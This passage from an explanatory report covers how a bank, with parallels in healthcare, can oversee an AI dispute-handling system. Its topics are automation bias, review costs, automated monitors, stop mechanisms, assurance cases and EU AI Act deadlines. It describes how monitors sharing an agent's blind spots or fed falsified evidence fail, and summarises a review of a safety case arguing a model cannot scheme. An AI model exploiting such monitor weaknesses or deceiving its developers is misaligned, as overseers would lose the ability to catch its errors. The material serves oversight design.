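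There is less evidence from finance. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), online participants chose between two invented index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. People who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence. The 3,700 participants (University of Bayreuth, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions*, 2026) were not bank employees checking cases.

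The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers had to accept or dispute an auditor's valuation of a patent. Among those whose companies used AI, the accepted value was nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. These managers deferred more to the AI evidence, but the experiment didn't test whether they would notice errors in it. Too little trust is also a problem. Moone (2026), in *Study*, notes that some experienced auditors who are unfamiliar with AI may be less inclined to accept its output, even when it could help them.

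Training or selection may reduce the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When an AI aid gave wrong advice on easy items, the academy group's odds of following it were about 61% lower than the public's, after adjustment for differences such as trust in AI.

Some studies of real work are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work than when online workers judged unfamiliar ones. A bank therefore can't assume its reviewers will catch errors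 at the rate found in any of these experiments, and has to measure their detection rate itself.

### What review costs, and why it weakens

Suppose a large bank's system handles 2,000 cases a day and gets 60 of them (3%) wrong. If employees review every case and catch half of the errors, 30 wrong decisions a day still reach customers. At three minutes per case, the review takes 100 staff hours a day, the work of about 13 full-time employees.

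To cut costs, the bank might reduce the time to one minute, which would save 67 hours a day. Evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), but effort matters. In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI, and they were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If an employee can approve a credit with one click but must fill in a form to refuse it, the bank should expect too many approvals.

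If 95% of a gate's alerts are false alarms, an employee has to open about 20 to find one real problem and may start dismissing them all. Psychologists call this disuse, and hospital staff call it alert fatigue.

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. An employee who has only approved drafts may not know which fact is missing from a dispute. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which fluent help from a language model made people feel they understood the material, although they learned the least. Less experienced people tend to rely more on automation, so review could get worse as employees who once handled disputes themselves leave.

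### Making review work

A reviewer needs evidence other than what the system selected, such as the bank's own list of the customer's calls, with a link to each recording. A written explanation from the model is a poor substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to check, and that explanations don't consistently reduce this bias.

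Asking employees to decide before they see the system's answer can help, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. But it isn't enough, because the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still abandoned correct answers. For severe cases, the bank could have one employee decide without ever seeing the system's answer and a second employee settle any disagreement between the first employee and the system.

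Reviewers must also be able to refuse an action without asking a manager, and the bank shouldn't count a refusal against their daily target. If an employee has approved 5,000 cases in a row, the bank should find out whether the system is that good or the employee has stopped checking.

A bank can estimate what share of errors its employees catch by adding cases with known mistakes to the review queue and blocking them from taking effect. If employees catch 50 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. If they also find 30 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 60 in total. This calculation works only if the seeded errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, so the bank should copy them from past incidents. It also needs to tell employees about the practice and use the results to improve the process, or they may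 spend their time hunting for seeded errors.

The bank should spend more time reviewing cases where an error would do more harm. An employee might spend 15 minutes examining each payment to another bank but check only a small random sample of $20 credits. The bank should base the level of review on facts in its records, such as the amount or the age of the account, because a model that misreads a case may also rate it as low risk.

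### Can software do the reviewing?

An automated monitor can check all 2,000 cases. Suppose it flags 80% of the 60 wrong ones and 5% of the 1,940 right ones. Employees then receive 145 cases, of which 48 contain an error. Spending 15 minutes on each takes them about 36 hours in total. If the extra time per case lets them catch 90% of those errors, about 17 wrong decisions a day remain. The bank ends up with fewer errors and uses fewer staff hours than if employees reviewed every case for three minutes.

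The result depends on the monitor finding errors that the system missed. If the monitor shares the system's blind spots and flags only 40% of the wrong cases, about 38 errors a day remain, which is more than before. Employees wouldn't notice the difference by looking only at the flagged cases.

A trial with 72 doctors supports using models to guide a reviewer's attention. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained errors, but here the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light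 from that of the accuracy figure.

Results are weaker when a model is the agent's only guard. He et al. tested a guard in which a model judged each action before it ran. With Claude Opus 4.6, the airline tasks had 11 violations with this guard and 11 with no guard. All their methods used the same underlying models, so the guard may have shared the agent's misunderstandings. Whoever supplies a monitor's evidence can also mislead it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that how much imaging agents deferred to false findings depended on the supposed source.

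The transfer system should therefore use code to check dates, amounts and missing calls, and a model from another supplier to look for problems that code can't define, such as a misleading sentence in a letter. *Think Before You Act* (2026) similarly combines code that checks the facts with a separate model that has to reach a set probability before an action goes ahead.

Employees also need to review some of the cases the monitor accepted. In the example, 1,855 cases a day pass, including 12 wrong ones. A random sample of 100 a day would contain about 13 errors over 20 working days. If the monitor caught only 40% of the errors, the sample would contain about 39, enough for the bank to notice the increase even if reviewers missed some.

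### Stopping the system and working by hand

Some faults are too widespread to review case by case. The program should automatically stop posting credits, without requiring confirmation from the model, if, for example, the ledger shows a credit that nobody approved or refusals by employees suddenly double. Staff also need a stop button they have tested, because changing the software during a crisis can make losses worse, as it did when Knight Capital's employees tried it.

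Stopping everything could cause new harm, because the bank will miss its legal deadlines if the timers stop along with the payments. The stop should block new automatic credits but leave the call recordings, the case list and the deadline alerts running on separate software.

Employees then have to do the work themselves. Suppose handling a dispute by hand takes 20 minutes. The 13 employees who used to review 2,000 cases a day can now complete about 300, so a one-day stop leaves 1,700 cases waiting. The bank has several business days to handle most of them, but a week-long stop would leave more than 8,000. The bank needs a list of waiting cases sorted by deadline and an agreement for other trained staff to help.

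Like the waterworks staff, these employees need regular practice for the fallback to work. The bank could have each of them handle a few real disputes by hand every month, and switch the whole system off for half a day once or twice a year. These exercises would also give reviewers practice judging cases for themselves.

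## What evidence should be in hand before the system is trusted?

The bank now has test results, limits on what the system can do, and measurements of how many errors employees catch. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the system post credits. An assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence, puts the grounds for that decision in writing so that others can challenge them.

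### A claim that could turn out false

A claim such as "the system is safe" is too vague for anyone to test. The bank's claim might read:

> When a confirmed holder of a consumer account calls in English to dispute one transfer, version 3 of the system sets a wrong deadline or omits a required notice in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. It posts no credit above $2,000 without an employee's approval.

This claim does not cover business accounts, calls in Spanish or calls about several transfers. The bank therefore needs evidence that the program recognises these cases and passes them to employees, as it must.

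*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that developers of the most advanced models have no established industry standards from which to derive specific safety requirements. The bank has an advantage here because § 1005.11 already sets the deadlines it must meet and the notices it must give.

The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For example, the bank might argue that 3,000 randomly chosen disputes without a wrong deadline support the one-in-1,000 figure for deadlines. Engineers call a doubt that could undo such an argument a defeater. A complaint might reveal a run of wrong deadlines, which would contradict the claim. Or an employee might find that the bank tested version 2, so the results could be accurate but irrelevant to version 3. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a systematic search for such doubts. The bank can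 answer a doubt with new evidence, narrow the claim to avoid it, or record it as a risk that whoever signs the case must accept.

### Finding the hazards first

An argument can cover only dangers that somebody has identified. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces it to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken component.

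The analysis has four steps. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the bank, one loss is a customer going without money she is owed. The team then maps who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. Here the program controls the customer's account by posting a credit, and the ledger's reply is the feedback. Third, the team works out how each control action could be unsafe. For this step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist that covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early. Finally, the team describes how each unsafe action could happen and uses the result to set constraints on the system.

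| Provisional credit | How it could happen | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The customer's letter has arrived but nobody has scanned it | The program withholds credit only if the log shows that she was told to write and an employee has checked the post |
| Wrongly given | She calls twice, and the system opens two cases for one transfer | The ledger accepts one credit per disputed transfer, whatever the case number |
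| Given too late | The model takes the date from her second call | The program uses the earliest call on the telephone log until an employee settles the date |
| Stopped too soon | A merchant claims that she authorised the transfer, and the model closes the case | The program reverses a credit only after an employee records a finding |

No component breaks in any of these four scenarios, so a list of component failures could miss them all. The second constraint also closes a gap in the earlier duplicate protection, which allowed one credit per case number.

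STPA takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found language models effective at working through the checklist, though people still have to decide which scenarios matter. The bank can use STPA to decide what to test or prevent, but not to estimate how often a failure will happen.

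The people and tools that maintain the system need the same analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to software that uses a language model, and the hazards included an unlogged model call, two documents from different model versions, and a report issued with unresolved errors.

### The case for the transfer system

The bank can divide its main claim into seven smaller ones and decide in advance what would refute each.

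| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources are current | Effective dates for every policy, and tests with last year's policy beside this year's | A live case that relied on a superseded policy |
| Rules match the law | Test cases with answers from a lawyer who didn't write the rules, and a solver's search for gaps | A case where the engine and the regulation give different deadlines |
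| Facts are right | Extracted facts compared with labelled calls, including calls about new accounts | More wrong dates in a random sample than the case allows |
| Procedure is followed | Logs of each notice, with its wording and time | More missing notices than the case allows |
| Actions are bounded | Attempts to exceed the caps or trigger a payment through a merchant's letter | One credit above the cap without approval |
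| Failures are detected | Seeded errors in the review queue, and daily comparisons with the ledger | A detection rate below the agreed minimum |
| Changes are re-tested | A test record for every version in use | A live version with no test record |

The allowances for each type of error must sum to no more than the overall limit. Suppose the bank allows outdated sources to cause errors in 0.02% of disputes, rule errors in 0.01%, wrong facts in 0.05% and missing notices in 0.02%. The total is then at most 0.1%, or one case in 1,000, whether or not the errors occur in the same cases. Proving that each small allowance is met would take far more cases than testing the total, so the bank should rely mainly on the whole-workflow test.

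The sub-claim about detection needs evidence, because it is easy to assume that an employee who can reject an output is a safeguard. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined advice that a model gave clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to have adopted the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partially in 42, so 58% of the potentially harmful responses seem to have influenced care.

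### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

Much of this evidence depends on good records of individual cases. For each dispute, the bank should keep the following:

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Input | The recording, the transcript and the version of the transcription software |
| Documents | The passages retrieved, with their versions and effective dates |
| Extracted facts | Each value and its source, including values marked "unknown" |
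| Rules | The rule version, the rules applied and the result |
| Model and instructions | The exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the raw output |
| Tool calls | Each request and reply, with its time and idempotency key |
| Approvals | Who approved the action, what they saw and what they changed |
| Final action | The ledger entry, the letters and the exact words of each notice |

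The bank has to store the model's outputs as well as its inputs, because a rerun may give a different answer, or may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

The records also let the bank find everyone affected by a mistake. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports that an error in how the QRISK2 risk calculator read medical codes forced clinicians in the National Health Service (NHS) to review seven years' worth of patients again. If the bank learns that one version of its rules counted a public holiday as a business day, it should be able to list, within minutes, every case decided under that version.

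The bank can test its records by giving an outside auditor 20 closed cases and asking for the reason behind each deadline. If the auditor has to question the engineers, the records are incomplete. The records contain private information, so the bank should also log who opens them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

### Which changes need new tests

The evidence applies only to the configuration that the bank tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends tracking versions, monitoring for drift and periodically re-validating models that judge clinical output, because medical standards change and a model that works in one hospital may not work in another.

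A new model or an edited prompt should trigger the whole-workflow test. A new policy document or a rebuilt index calls for new retrieval tests, and an amended regulation needs test cases dated just before and after the change. If engineers add a tool or raise a payment limit, they should also repeat the STPA for the affected actions. If a change to a letter can't affect facts, deadlines, payments or the meaning of a notice, checking the letter is enough. Staff would put off useful fixes if every spelling correction required 3,000 test disputes.

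Changing the documents a system retrieves can matter as much as changing the model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that, in a test with multiple-choice radiology questions, clean evidence written by clinicians raised the models' average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. This evidence was a best case, so an ordinary document library would probably help less. Still, a bank that replaces its policy library has good reason to retest the system even if the model stays the same.

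An unannounced model update from the supplier is harder to handle because the bank doesn't know that anything has changed. The bank should ask for a fixed model version and run the same set of, say, 200 disputes every night. If an update makes 1% of disputes fail, 200 independent cases have an 87% chance of including at least one failure. An update that affects only new accounts would go unnoticed if the set contained none, so the bank should also watch live figures such as the share of calls classified as inquiries. If the nightly run reveals a new failure, the system should go back to preparing drafts until it passes the full tests.

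### Giving the system authority in stages

The first trial can use closed cases, which puts no customer at risk. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system this way on the records of 277 patients, sampled from a database of more than two million adults in north-west England. The system recognised every patient in the sample who had a clinical issue, but it identified all the issues and the right interventions for only 46.9% of patients. Testing only whether the system noticed a problem would have missed these failures.

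The transfer system might go through the following stages. The thresholds are examples, and each bank has to set its own according to how much harm it can accept.

| Stage | What the system may do | Needed to move up | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | Process past disputes | Every minimum in the test plan | A serious failure that engineers can't explain |
| Live trial without action | Process today's calls while employees decide them | No wrong deadline in 3,000 disputes | A change to the model or rules |
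| Drafts | Speak to customers and prepare credits for approval | No missing notice in 3,000 calls, and employees catch 80% of seeded errors | Employees' corrections double |
| Small credits | Post up to $200 without approval | Three months in which nothing refutes a sub-claim | A duplicate credit, or a credit to an unconfirmed caller |
| Full claim | Post up to $2,000 without approval | | Any of the above, or a credit with an incomplete record |

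Moving the system up a stage should require signatures, but an automatic trigger or one employee's decision should be enough to move it back. The stages should also be tied to the system's version, unlike Doctronic's phases in Utah, which are tied to patient numbers.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists safeguards as a hazard when they don't match a model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Raising the limit on credits from $200 to $2,000 can create this hazard even if the model doesn't change, because a monthly sample that was adequate for small credits may reveal a large error too late.

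### What the NHS experience shows

The NHS in England has had standards for this kind of evidence since 2009. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. A manufacturer's safety case can serve many hospitals, but each hospital also has to assess the software in its own setting. The same division makes sense for a bank. A model supplier can report how its model performs in general, but only the bank can show that its policies are current and its employees catch errors.

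Clinical safety officers, clinicians trained in digital safety, carry out the assessments. They keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the measures against them. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the organisation reviews and signs off the risk plan, safety case report and hazard log for some products before it authorises their release.

In practice, many organisations have no such documents. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Among the deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. No central body monitors compliance. The undocumented software may still be safe, but nobody can check the reasoning behind its use.

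NHS England says the standards don't adequately address new technologies such as AI, and its consultation on revising them closed in September 2026. Health bodies have a duty only to "have regard to" the current versions, but recent changes in the law would let future versions bind both health bodies and their IT suppliers.

### When the case only confirms what its authors believe

A safety case can be complete and still fail to show that a system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had come to treat the safety case as paperwork, and it missed serious dangers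 in the design.

A bank could make the same mistake after 50,000 disputes without a complaint. Customers who never heard about the written confirmation don't know they have anything to complain about. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that developers may unintentionally choose tests that are less likely to reveal a problem. The bank's team could do this by testing only clear recordings.

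Someone outside the project should try to refute the safety case. Defenders of safety cases argue, plausibly, that writing one exposes hidden assumptions, a view that *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes from the Health Foundation, a British charity. But the Nimrod case shows that writing isn't enough if everyone involved shares the assumption.

In a recent safety case for a language model, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to scheme, which means pursuing hidden goals while deceiving its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found important gaps between the case and the rigour needed for a decision to trust a model. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. A bank could use the same method of review, but the case covers only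 one dangerous ability of a model and provides no evidence about workflows. The reviewers also acknowledge that public criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases.

Independent reviewers may disagree about the same evidence. In *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026), two people assessed 90 controls at three invented organisations and agreed on 72.2% of the ratings. A bank should therefore have two reviewers work separately and then explain their differences. The reviewers need the raw logs and the freedom to choose their own test cases. Otherwise, they can challenge only what the project team chooses to show them.

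### Signatures, suppliers and incidents

A named executive should sign the whole case and accept the remaining risk. A lawyer should sign for the rules, and the manager of the disputes team should confirm that employees can take over the work by hand. The outside reviewers should sign a statement of what they tried to refute, with any unresolved objections attached. Each signer must be able to refuse without the project team's agreement.

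To complete the case, the bank needs its suppliers to tell it the exact model version, when they plan to withdraw it, which failures they already know about, and whether the bank may run its own tests. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, will require some of this for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system and its suppliers must specify the necessary information, technical access and assistance in a written agreement.

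A company can also become the provider, for example by adapting someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But it is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital should look for such a clause before building on the product.

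The bank should record near misses as well as actual harm, and identify which sub-claim each incident refutes. If a customer receives two credits, engineers might suspect a retry, a second case or an employee's manual payment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a root-cause argument for this situation, in which the team tests the competing explanations, fixes the cause and shows that the fix removes the hazard. The system should go back a stage until the team has done this.

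Reports to authorities cover a much narrower set of events. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, defines these to include deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Financial firms already report major technology incidents under a separate EU law. The draft would require them to file an additional AI Act report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A late $1,800 credit would probably not qualify, so the bank's internal reports may be the only record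 of it.

### What the EU will require, and when

The AI Act will make much of this evidence compulsory for high-risk uses. Providers' duties will include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties, mainly because the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were not ready.

The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include credit, insurance and critical infrastructure, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The duty to report serious incidents was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems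 apply.

A European version of the transfer system might not count as high-risk, because a provisional credit is a refund rather than a loan and so doesn't obviously belong in the Act's credit category. Cooley notes that the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot was not postponed and has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. At the waterworks, a model that drafts work orders would probably fall outside the definition, but one that hides alarms might still fall within it.

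High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could give an institution a legal reason to leave a flawed system unchanged. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new language model counts as a significant change, since suppliers replace models far more often than banks or hospitals redesign their workflows.
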